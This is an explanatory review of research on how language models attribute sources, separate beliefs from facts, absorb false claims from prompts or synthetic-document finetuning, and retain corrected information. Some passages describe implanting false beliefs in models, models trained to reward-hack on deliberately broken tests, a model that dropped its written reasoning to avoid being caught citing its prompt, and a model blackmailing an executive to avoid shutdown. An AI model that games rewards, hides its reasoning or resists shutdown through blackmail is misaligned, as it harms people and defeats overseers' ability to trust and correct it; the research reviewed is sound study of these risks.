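In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested whether models make this mistake. Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that distinguishes what people perceived from what they imagined. On half the trials, the model was given a pair of words, such as "bed" and "pillow", and had to repeat the second. On the other half, it was given only "bed" and had to generate the second word. It also rated how closely the words were related, labeled the second word as external (supplied) or internal (its own), and rated its confidence.

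The six models all had public weights. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, and the others were Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Ranjan's group arranged the conversation in three ways:

- **Single turn:** the model completed all the steps for one pair in a single reply.
- **Trial chain:** the model completed the same steps over four turns, so the source question came shortly after the word.
- **Episodic chain:** the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs, and only then answered source questions about them.

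All six models correctly attributed all of their own words in both the single turn and the trial chain. A model that always answered "internal" would do equally well, so this score means little without the score for supplied words. Llama 3.3 correctly attributed 94.4% of supplied words in the single turn and 100% in the trial chain, so it could clearly tell them from its own. Gemma 3 12B correctly attributed only 47.9% of supplied words in the trial chain.

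Many errors on supplied words began before the source question, when a model failed to repeat the word. For example, if the prompt supplies "bed" and "pillow" but the model writes "bed" and "sleep", and then correctly says the second word was its own, the experiment still counts an error. When the whole task was in a single turn, Gemma 3 12B failed to repeat 63.2% of the supplied words correctly, but it correctly attributed all 53 that it did repeat. Splitting the task into turns, in the trial chain, reduced the repetition failures to 10.4%, but the model correctly attributed only 53.5% of the 129 words it repeated.

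### After a delay

In the episodic chain, models attributed words correctly at these rates:

| **Condition** | **Supplied words** | **The model's own words** |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| Feedback after each answer | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Both conditions together | 66.4% | 47.6% |

Ranjan's group link the advantage for supplied words to the source-monitoring framework, which holds that perceived items leave more sensory detail in memory. But the advantage could also come from a tendency to answer "external". Without feedback, the models answered "external" about 69% of the time, although only half the words were external. One version of Gemma 3 27B labeled all its own words external in 376 of 400 conversations.

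A measure called d′ separates this habit from a real ability to tell the sources apart:

d′ = z(share of supplied words called external) − z(share of own words called external)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that calls 80% of all words external, whatever their source, labels 80% of the supplied words and 20% of its own words correctly. Its d′ is 0 because it can't tell the two kinds of words apart. Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ of about 0, which makes the habit of favoring one answer a better explanation than sensory detail.

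Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. A model that favored neither answer would score 2.01 if it got about 84% of each kind of word right.

For a model, the delay between the word and the question consists only of more text, and the whole test took place in one conversation. Having text in its context therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. However, Ranjan's group left the maximum context length at the software's default for each model. If some conversations exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have dropped out, and the models could only have guessed about them.

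Without feedback, models correctly attributed only 79.1% of the supplied words they had repeated correctly, so misreading does not explain the errors after the delay.

### What feedback changed

In half the delayed tests, each new message began by telling the model whether its last answer was right. This feedback removed the average advantage for supplied words, but its effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.3's d′ after 10 pairs rose to 2.28, though the model now tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, which means it called its own words external more often than it did the supplied words. A model that is wrong this consistently is still responding to some difference between the two kinds of word, but reverses the labels.

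The feedback may also have made the sources easier to identify. As the model worked through the pairs, it received feedback on either whether it had correctly repeated a supplied word or whether its own word was new. A model could later use these comments to identify the source instead of working it out from the original trial. But feedback also multiplied the odds of misreading a supplied word by 3.7.

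People in similar experiments score well above chance but far from perfectly, and they also tend to mistake imagined words for perceived ones. In the delayed test, the models' confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. So a model's confidence that the user supplied some detail earlier in a long conversation is little evidence that the user did.

### Asking about an answer the model has just given

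*Context or Knowledge* (2026) tests whether models look back when they report a source. A model reads a document and answers a question about a simple fact, such as a country's capital or a book's author. It must then say whether its answer came from the document ("context") or from its own "knowledge". Each dialogue is shorter than 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the document remains available to the model.

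As a model reads, it stores the results of its internal processing for each token and reuses them later. The researchers kept the text of a dialogue the same but took some of these stored results from a different run. They found that the model's report of where information came from depended on a state left over from answering the question, not just on the document still in its context. They call this state a source trace.

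This suggests that a model may do more than search the document again when someone asks where its answer came from. But the researchers leave open whether the trace records that the document contained the answer, that the model used the document, or both. These can differ because the model may not have needed the document to answer.

### When the passage agrees with training

A model's report of where its answer came from is hardest to check when the document and the training data give the same answer. *The Attribution Blind Spot* describes an attempt to handle such cases by looking inside the model for a sign that the answer came from memory.

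The method runs the model once with the passage and once without it, and records the internal state at the last token in selected layers (layers are the successive stages of the model's processing). It then subtracts the state without the passage from the state with it, and reduces the difference at each layer to one number. A simple classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data. The reasoning is that a passage the model has seen before should change its internal state differently from a new one.

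The researchers tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 short Wikipedia passages each. The classifier's accuracy, measured by area under the curve (AUC), averaged 0.836 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. An AUC of 0.836 means that, given one passage from the training data and one from outside it, the classifier would give the training passage the higher score 83.6% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Standard methods based on how predictable the text was to the model scored only 0.55 to 0.60. The full classifier also used information from the model's written output and its word probabilities, but removing this lowered the average only to 0.833.

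This test detects that a model could have answered from memory. The model may still have read the familiar passage carefully and answered from it, and the researchers say their method can't certify the source of any one reply.

The classifier may not detect even that. The "training" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "new" ones from after February 2018. All nine models are much more recent, and their developers very probably trained them on later versions of Wikipedia too. The models had therefore probably seen some of the "new" passages, and the classifier may have picked up differences between older and newer articles. Matching the passages by topic changed the AUC by at most 0.06 in three models, but similar topics don't guarantee similar dates. On a different set of Wikipedia passages, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, about the level of guessing. The researchers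 attribute this to differences in where those passages came from, but a classifier that relied on an article's age could also fail if the two groups were equally old.

### Keeping a speaker's belief apart from the facts

Other tests make the source obvious and check whether a model can report what a speaker believes when the belief is false. For example, a user tells a chatbot that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes humans use. The correct answer is 10%, but in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou says that ChatGPT instead asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth.

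Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. But when the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that…", the newer models lost 1.6% in accuracy, compared with 15.5% for the older ones.

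The newer models can therefore distinguish a false belief from the facts, at least when the belief is Mary's. Their difficulty with "I believe" seems to come more from a tendency to correct the user than from an inability to track who believes what.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found more direct evidence of this. They took 1,000 statements from the same collection, half of them false, and put each into 18 versions of the question "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", replacing "believe" with expressions such as "suppose" or "was told". The right answer was always "yes". They measured how much more accurate 10 models with public weights were when X was true than when it was false.

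With "believe", the gap was 28 percentage points. It grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain", but reversed to −14 with "seriously doubt". The reversal makes sense if models are checking the facts. If someone says they seriously doubt a false claim, their doubt is justified, so a model that checks the claim will correctly answer "yes". If the claim is true, the doubt looks mistaken, and the model may answer "no" even though the person has just said they doubt it.

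The models' written reasoning often shows this. Gemma 3 12B read that someone supposed the First Crusade was meant to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. It replied that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule and concluded that the answer was "no". In a sample of 9,000 replies, 42.9% checked the facts in this way. When the claim was false, the replies that checked the facts were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

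That comparison alone doesn't prove that fact-checking caused the errors, because a prompt that invites fact-checking may be harder for other reasons. Nguyen and Salim therefore added instructions about fact-checking. On false claims, the models answered correctly at these rates:

| **Expression** | **No added instruction** | **Must check facts** | **May check facts** | **Told not to check facts** |
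|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

All three instructions mentioned "the user's stated belief", and that wording alone may explain why accuracy rose slightly even when the models were free to check the facts or not. Forbidding fact-checking helped much more. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model acknowledged 33% of false beliefs introduced by "believe" without that instruction and 96% with it. Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% without any of the instructions, so not all models have this problem.

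Telling models not to check facts did not remove every gap in accuracy between true and false claims. With "vaguely remember", models given this instruction were still right only 62.0% of the time on false claims, compared with 89.1% on true ones. Nguyen and Salim tested only models with public weights, and only in single exchanges.

People's judgements about beliefs depend on wording too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compares how people and 41 models complete a story about where someone thinks an object is. Both were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the text said he "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said he "looks for" it there. Saying that someone "thinks" something may hint that it is false. So when a model's answer changes with the verb, the model has not necessarily failed to track the source.

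### A correct source and a true claim

Some source tests measure only whether a model can identify where a claim came from, not whether it can judge if the claim is true. In one part of *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a model receives a numbered conversation and a list of notes that another system has taken from it for later use. The model has to name the message that most directly establishes each note. The instructions call this "source attribution, not truth verification". If a user wrote in message 3 that cakes bake at 450 °F, "message 3" is the correct answer even if the model considers the figure wrong or dangerous.

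A wrong answer can sometimes reveal more than a correct one about what a model takes to be true. Gemma 3 12B wrongly denied that the user assumed the Holy Land was under Buddhist rule, because the model itself judged the claim false. A correct "yes" would not have shown whether the model believed the claim.

Nguyen and Salim asked Llama 3.1 8B about source and truth separately, using the questions "Do I believe that X?" and "Is it true that X?". When X was false, the model acknowledged the user's belief 59% of the time and rejected the claim 83% of the time. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, the model must have both attributed the claim correctly and called it false in at least 42% of cases (59 + 83 − 100).

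These claims contradicted facts that the model usually knew, and it had no document with arguments for them. Given a persuasive passage, a model might name the document as its source and also say that the claim is true. Higham's participants similarly believed details they knew someone had suggested to them. But if the model is asked "Is it true?" in the same conversation, it may answer "yes" only because it takes the document as the authority for that conversation.

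## Tests of whether models use a supplied claim elsewhere and defend it

A model that says a supplied claim is true may believe it or may only be deferring to the document. Researchers have therefore also tested whether models use the claim when nobody asks about it and defend it when someone objects. They compared claims supplied in a prompt with claims they had trained into the model's weights.

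### Four classes of claim and three ways to insert them

Slocum and colleagues use belief depth to mean how much an inserted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. They examine the model's internal activations, and they also test whether the model applies the claim to related matters and whether it defends the claim.

They chose 24 false claims that conflict to different degrees with what a model already knows:

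| **Class** | **Claims** | **Example** | **Conflict with training** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge, but sounds plausible |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment in 2022 that removed abortion protections | Contradicts news that the model may have seen |
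| After the training cutoff | 5 | The tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025 never took effect | None, because the model's training data end earlier |

The cake claim is one of the egregious ones. Every claim came with a background story, several paragraphs long, describing a world in which it was true. The cake story included other odd advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

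The researchers inserted each claim into Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, in three ways. The first was a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message). Claude wrote 20 of these, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly and tries to replace one association, such as the one between "cake baking" and "350 °F", while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

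The third was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model further on generated documents that all assume a claim is true. For each claim, the researchers generated 40,000 documents, including articles and textbook passages, with about 20 million tokens in total. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Only the system prompt puts the claim in the model's context. The other two methods change the weights, so they show how a model behaves when a claim has become part of its trained knowledge, or when the attempt to add it has failed.

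### Using the claim in other tasks

Three tests check whether the claim affects how a model handles related matters. A downstream task is practical work in which the claim matters, such as programming the smart oven. A question about causal implications is about something that follows from the claim, such as bakery safety rules, but doesn't mention the claim. A Fermi estimate is a rough figure, such as the bakery's maintenance budget, calculated from a chain of guesses.

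Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted the false story or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous replies. Under the judge's instructions, a reply to a causal question counted as belief in the truth if it mentioned nothing from the false story, but a reply to a Fermi estimate counted as ambiguous if it mentioned neither story.

Suppose 20 of 100 replies use 450 °F, 20 use 350 °F and 60 mention no temperature. The rule for causal questions gives the false claim a score of 20%, and the rule for Fermi estimates gives it 50%. We can therefore compare the three methods within a test, but we can't compare scores across tests.

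Models with a persuasive system prompt used the claims in all three tests about as readily as models trained with SDF. Both used them at high rates in the downstream tasks, except when the claims were egregious. Direct weight edits performed poorly throughout. They often changed one aspect of a claim but not the rest, so the model might repeat a new fact but not reason from it.

But a model can mention a claim without relying on it. One false story said that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match Fibonacci ratios. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, the prompted model cited this theory as a reason for rising demand and estimated $23 million. The model with edited weights ignored the theory and estimated $23.4 million, while the SDF model cited it and estimated $66 million. These are single replies, and the differences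 may be due to chance, but a judge looking for specific false details could count the prompted model's reply as belief even if the theory did not affect its estimate.

The results also show why direct questions are not enough. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied training documents with paraphrases of a single story, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the indirect tests.

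### Defending the claim

The researchers first challenged the claims by telling each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from what it "actually" believed. SDF models then gave the false claim only slightly less often, while prompted models gave it much less often. For example, the prompted model correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected the 2022 amendment, but the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

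Slocum and colleagues conclude that the system prompt never changed the model's underlying belief. The drop shows that the model could still reach its trained answer. But the instruction, like the warnings given to witnesses, also gave the model a reason to stop trusting the system prompt, if it had trusted it before.

The instruction also tests something different in each model. The prompted model's weights are unchanged, so it can still give the answer it learned in training. SDF may have made that answer harder to retrieve, in which case the SDF model keeps the false claim because it has no other answer to give.

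In at least one case, a model could still recall the older answer after training. The researchers trained another model, Qwen3-32B, on the cake claim and told it to think critically before answering. It noted that 350 °F is common advice but still chose 450 °F. Letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken its support for the claims it had been trained on. It changed sides during its reasoning in at most about 10% of replies.

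In the critique test, each model was shown an answer containing the false claim, told that it came from another model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model replied that the Kansas amendment had failed, with 59% voting against it. The SDF model quibbled over a detail about an abortion ban and maintained that the amendment had passed. Because the models were told there was an error, one that finds an error may partly be following the prompt. Missing the false claim even while looking for an error is stronger evidence of what a model takes to be true.

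Finally, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against each claim over four turns. SDF models usually kept defending the claim, often with details from their training documents, while prompted models often backed down. Backing down did not always mean accepting the truth. In the Kansas debate, the prompted model apologised and called its account "problematic", but never said that the amendment had failed. It may have been placating the other speaker.

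The overall pattern was:

| **Test** | **Persuasive system prompt** | **Direct weight edits** | **SDF** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Usually uses the claim | Seldom uses it | Usually uses it |
| "What you actually believe" | Much weaker than on a plain question | Weak | Only slightly weaker |
| Critique | Often rejects the claim | Weak | Usually misses the error |
| Debate | Often gives way | Weak | Usually holds on |

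Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) worked less reliably for egregiously false claims. One model used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to critique a text that contained it. A model can therefore rely on a claim in one task and reject it in another, even when it learned the claim in training.

### Pretending, disclaimers and new evidence

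A model might pass some of these tests by pretending to believe the claim. To check this, the researchers told the original Llama model to pretend that a false claim was true. It scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, so those questions can't distinguish belief from pretence. But its score fell sharply when the researchers told it to examine its own reasoning.

They also gave the models questions where a false answer would cause real harm. On subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model dropped the false claim much more often than the SDF model did. This is good evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to play along, since someone who is only pretending has little reason to keep it up when it could hurt somebody.

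Whether a model pretends during training also matters. The researchers trained one set of models on conversations whose system prompt gave a false story and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the prompt, the models no longer gave the false claim. In another test, the researchers only added a disclaimer to each training document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The disclaimer weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others.

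When asked, the model could easily tell from the disclaimer that a document was false, but this did not stop it from learning the claim. People can similarly remember a discredited account but forget why they doubted it, although the model may never have connected the disclaimer with the claim.

SDF models gave the false claim much less often when a simulated web search returned the true story. The original model had learned the truth in training, but its answers shifted similarly toward the false story when the search returned that instead. Slocum and colleagues infer that models are highly sensitive to authoritative text in their context, whether or not it is true.

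Of the tested ways to present evidence in the context, the system prompt had the least influence and documents from a web search had the most. The comparison of prompting with SDF used system prompts, so it may understate how strongly a model would defend a claim it found through a search.

### Passing the tests without the expected effect

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) give a reason for caution about models that pass all these tests. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can run. The trained model approved of reward hacking more than the original model did, including in related tasks, under adversarial instructions and in debate.

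To teach models to cheat, the researchers then rewarded them for solving 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Learning to cheat this way can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by blackmailing someone. Using a prompt during this training that describes cheating as acceptable largely prevents the wider misbehaviour. If the documents had made the models believe that cheating was acceptable, they should have had the same effect.

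Models that had learned to cheat after reading the documents misbehaved more than models that had learned to cheat without them. On a combined measure of misbehaviour, the first group scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in different training runs, and the second scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad behaviour, and that this outweighed the favourable description.

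This doesn't show that the cake claim is also shallow, because whether cheating is acceptable is a question of values, and Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims. The documents also steered later training when Jose and Stastny used them to create a new association instead of breaking an old one. But the model's answers did not indicate in advance that the two cases would differ. The behavioural tests measure a model's current responses, which may not predict what it will learn from later training.

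### Training a model to accept any claim in its prompt

If models hold claims from the prompt less firmly than claims learned in training, further training might change how they treat the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build a single model that treats any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knows. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

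Each training example consisted of a system prompt with one claim inside a tag labelled "facts", followed by a document that assumed the claim was true. In one example, the claim was that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared, and the document was an essay saying goodbye to it. Training taught the model to predict only the document, so it learned to write as though the tagged claim were true. The main version used 526,740 examples covering 1,025 claims.

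In the tests, the tag held a claim that the model had not seen in training. Training had therefore taught the model how to treat the tag, but the model got the claim itself from the context.

The training data also included documents about true claims, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. In other examples, the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant to the question, and the model learned to answer as the original Qwen3-8B had. Without these examples, the model often asserted false claims even when there was no tag. The researchers compared the result with the original model and with 25 separate models, each trained on one false claim with ordinary SDF.

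Some versions then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting as if the tagged claim were true without naming the tag or the prompt as its source.

In most tests, a language model judged whether each reply acted on the claim and whether it cited the prompt, either in the answer or in the reasoning before it. Sutradhar and Roger call the share of replies that acted on the claim without citing the prompt the belief rate. By "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes.

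### Following the claim and naming the prompt

In one comparison, the researchers trained the model on 40 false claims, varied the number of documents about each, and tested it on 80 new claims:

| **Documents per training claim** | **Follows the tagged claim** | **Follows it without naming the prompt** |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
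| 500 | 57% | 32% |

When the original model followed a claim, it named the prompt as its source about three times out of four. Training reduced this to a little under half the time.

The number of different claims mattered more than the number of documents about each. On simple questions about new claims, the score rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. These scores may include some replies that named the prompt. For replies that did not name it, Sutradhar and Roger report about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000.

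The same generator wrote the training and test claims, so the model may have become used to their style. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate without naming the prompt was lower, rising from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000. The method therefore works on claims from other sources, but it needs more training.

On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the model came close to models trained on a single claim, except for events after the cutoff. In downstream tasks such as debugging code, it cited the prompt much more often.

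Some of the model's replies misstated where the claim came from. Given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model began its reasoning with "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995" and calculated that the company was 28 years old. Its reply resembles the testimony of a witness who claims to have seen the screwdriver, although "I remember" may only imitate how people introduce facts.

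The scoring was sometimes questionable. One question asked how many years separated the founding of Facebook and the creation of Python "based on this account". The model reasoned from the tagged claim, "as per the given account", and the judge scored it as believing the claim without citing a source. But the question had asked for an answer based on an account, and the reply referred to that account.

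The two studies seem to disagree about models without special training. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models used false claims in related tasks about as readily as trained ones, while Sutradhar and Roger found a belief rate near zero for the original Qwen3-8B in similar tests. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because Sutradhar and Roger don't count replies that name the prompt. The prompts also differed, since Slocum and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model the best of 20 persuasive texts, while Sutradhar and Roger gave the much smaller Qwen3-8B a bare claim in a tag.

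### Resisting push-back

To test whether the model would defend a tagged claim, the researchers asked what it knew about the claim and whether it was accurate. They then objected twice, first telling the model that reliable sources disagreed and then that they had checked authoritative references. The model passed only if it asserted the claim at the start and still asserted it after both objections. Over 80 claims, with four conversations about each, the results were:

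| **Model** | **Still asserts the claim at the end** |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.6% |
| After training on documents | 47% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 55% |

The original model's score corresponds to about two conversations out of 320. This score doesn't show that the model adopted the claims and then gave them up, because a model also failed if it called a claim inaccurate at the start. The first question nearly amounted to a request to check the facts.

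The trained models' scores are easier to interpret because the models had to assert the claim three times. But the objections contained no evidence, so a model that had only learned to stand by its answers would also score well. The result is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it would be if the models had maintained the claim against a detailed argument.

The models trained on a single claim did better under push-back than either version. They also did better on a test where the user's question was based on the real facts rather than the tag. For example, a tag made New York City the capital of Canada and put it in the Himalayas, and the user asked for the best ferry routes for seeing the city's skyline. To pass, the model had to contradict the question's premise. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the score on this test.

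Egregious claims and claims about events after the training cutoff held up worst under push-back. This is unsurprising for egregious claims, which contradict what the model knows well. The model has no contrary knowledge about later events, but the prompt is its only evidence for them. Someone who has read a single report of an event similarly has little reason to insist on it once two people have said that better sources disagree.

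### Whether naming a source counts against belief

The belief rate counts a reply as a failure if it names the prompt, but a model can know a claim's source and still believe it, like the traveller who read the station board. In 22% of its replies, the original model both followed the tagged claim and named the prompt. The scoring doesn't show whether the model trusted the claim in those replies or only reported it.

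This matters most for events after the cutoff, where the trained models scored worse than ordinary SDF on every test of related tasks. Sutradhar and Roger explain that a model with no prior knowledge of an event attributes the claim to the context. Since the claim did come from the context, the lower scores may reflect accurate source-tracking as much as doubt. The poor results under push-back suggest that source-tracking isn't the whole explanation.

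The form of the supplied text had a similar effect. When the researchers put a news article or a policy document in the tag instead of a single sentence, Qwen3-8B's belief rate before reinforcement learning fell from 0.77 to about 0.4, because the model cited its source more often.

The rule also favours ordinary SDF. A model trained this way on one false claim has no tag in its prompt, so it can hardly lose points for citing one. Some of ordinary SDF's lead in downstream tasks may therefore come from the scoring.

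Citations are still worth recording, because a model that writes "the provided facts state that" may be treating the tag as an instruction, which Sutradhar and Roger wanted to rule out. It would be more informative to report replies in four groups, according to whether the model follows the claim and whether it names the prompt as its source, and to challenge each group separately. If models defended the claim just as well after naming the prompt as they did without naming it, naming it would not be a sign of disbelief.

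### Whether the reward taught only silence

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem because it rewarded nearly the same behaviour that Sutradhar and Roger then measured. They acknowledge that the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claims any more than before.

Their failed attempts show how easily this could happen. An early reward gave credit even when the model referred to the prompt indirectly. The model then followed the claim in 95% of its replies, but when asked directly about new claims, it cited the prompt in 78% to 93% of the replies that followed them. In another attempt, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0, because there was little text left in which it could be caught citing the prompt.

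For the final version, the researchers added ordinary questions to preserve the model's normal reasoning. They also ran their main tests on kinds of questions not used in training. The higher rates in those tests show that training carried over to new situations, but a learned habit of staying silent could also carry over.

Push-back is a better test because the model has to keep asserting the claim to pass. The increase from 47% to 55% suggests that the reward taught the model to do more than stay silent, but the increase is small enough that chance may explain much of it. The model also did slightly worse on questions that assumed the truth. Most of the resistance to push-back predated the reward, so the evidence for belief comes mainly from the document training.

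Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believes statements about its own situation. In one test, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did so in 8 of 120 runs with a tagged statement that the situation was real and in 13 of 120 without the statement, which is not a clear difference. The model rarely suspected a test to begin with, so it may have learned nothing new from the statement.

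The models that the two studies examined in detail are all smaller or older than today's leading ones. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models held trained claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, including in the GPT-4.1 family. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models may be harder to convince through a tag, because they have stronger prior knowledge and are better at noticing conflicts. After training on documents, their largest model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed tagged claims about 90% of the time, but it followed them without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time. They interpret this as mostly obedience to the tag, though the larger model may also have been better at tracking where the claims came from.

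## What remains after a supplied claim is corrected or removed

Suppose the user who supplied the cake document now writes that its figure of 450 °F was a misprint, and asks again how hot the oven should be. A model that was only reporting the document, or following an implied instruction to use it, should go back to answering 350 °F. If it still leans towards 450 °F, neither would fully explain its answer.

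A return to 350 °F is less informative because it could happen whether the model had believed the supplied claim or only reported it. The warnings given to witnesses leave the same ambiguity. If the model keeps using the claim, that doesn't prove belief either, because it may be repeating familiar wording or staying consistent with its earlier replies.

### Claims that people keep using after a correction

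People often go on using a claim after learning that it is false. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, studied this with a story about a warehouse fire. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes the story in detail. Participants read in a series of short messages that the fire may have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group also read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and later that the closet had been empty. The control group learned from the start that it was empty.

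Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but the first group referred to the flammable materials more often when explaining the fire. The difference was large, about one and a half standard deviations. In *The Implications of Corrections*, Bush, Johnson and Seifert define this continued influence effect as relying on invalidated information despite knowing it is inaccurate. They credit Wilkes and Leatherbarrow with finding it in 1988.

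Johnson and Seifert found that people kept using the false information after it was corrected if it supplied a cause for the fire, but not if the text mentioned it only in passing. Giving them another plausible cause reduced this reliance more than denying the first one, presumably because a denial leaves the fire unexplained.

Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers and confirmed the effect. Participants divided ten points among possible answers to questions such as where the explosions probably happened. But the control group never read about paint or gas cylinders. Laurent and colleagues also describe two online experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers, in which the control group read that a closet reportedly containing these things had been empty. That group and the group given a correction then referred to paint and gas equally often. Either the correction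 had worked, or mentioning paint and gas is enough to suggest a cause. A good test therefore needs a control that mentions the false detail as often as the corrected version does.

Forgetting the correction can't fully explain the effect, because people can know that the closet was empty and still reason as if it had held paint. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), the effect occurs even when people remember the retraction well, and warning them about it in detail weakens it but doesn't eliminate it.

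### A corrected meeting day

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, ran a correction test on nine models with public weights. In one of the 200 items, the text says that the meeting is on Thursday, then corrects this to Monday. Ding compares the probabilities the model gives the two days as continuations of "To confirm, the meeting is on". Both days come from the context, so knowledge from training plays no part. In the control text, the first sentence says that the dinner is on Thursday, so the word "Thursday" still appears.

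Compared with this control, the corrected statement multiplied the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by between 1.75 and 9.6 in eight of the nine models. These models could still usually answer "Monday". If the odds in the control were 1 to 100, for example, even the largest increase would raise them only to about 1 to 10. Ding writes that the eight models still prefer a corrected value, but an increase in the odds doesn't establish that preference.

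The control also doesn't rule out simple repetition. Language models tend to continue a repeated phrase as it continued before, and only the corrected text contains "the meeting is on Thursday". Seven of the models were base models, which lack the further training used to make a chatbot. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, leaned towards the old day, while its instruction-trained version leaned away from it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still leaned towards the old day, so instruction training doesn't always remove the effect.

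To find out how the old day reaches the answer, Ding blocked parts of the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model uses what it has stored about earlier words. In six models, the effect persisted when the answer could not attend to the Thursday sentence, but disappeared when no later words could attend to it. The old day must have reached the answer through the text in between, including the correction.

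In the other three models, blocking only the answer's access to the Thursday sentence halved or removed the effect, which suggests that the answer drew on that sentence directly. But in two of them, both Qwen models, some of the effect remained even when all later words lost access, so a direct route can't fully explain it. Either way, the correction adds a new statement without erasing what the model stored about the old one. Ding concludes that appending a correction is weaker than removing the original text.

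### When a user takes a claim back

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested what happens after a user insists on a wrong answer over several turns and then withdraws it. The main measure is the probability that the model gives the wrong answer after the withdrawal, minus the probability that it gives that answer in a clean conversation.

On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9.6% in a clean conversation, 92.6% under pressure, and 10.7% once the user asked it to ignore the pressure. This looks like compliance, since the model dropped the answer almost completely when the request changed. On a harder set of questions, the probability rose from 8.1% to 97.1% and then fell only to 34.3%. The model may have known the correct answers to these questions less securely.

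Shnaidman tested seven models on both sets of questions, for 14 combinations. When the user said the earlier claim was wrong, only 2 of the 14 returned to normal. Asking the model to verify the answer itself restored 3. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored 11, and deleting it restored all 14.

Only 2 of 14 combinations counted as "normal", but each had to meet five criteria at once. A combination could fail even when withdrawing the claim had a large effect. For example, Qwen2.5-14B failed on the misconceptions after a request to ignore the pressure, even though the wrong answer's probability had fallen from 93.3% to 11.3%, close to its original 7.6%.

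Across all the combinations, the wrong answer was still about 30 percentage points more likely after pressure and a request to ignore it than in a clean conversation. In the controls that mentioned the wrong answer without pressure, the increase was 5 to 17 points, so mere mention may explain up to about half of the lasting effect.

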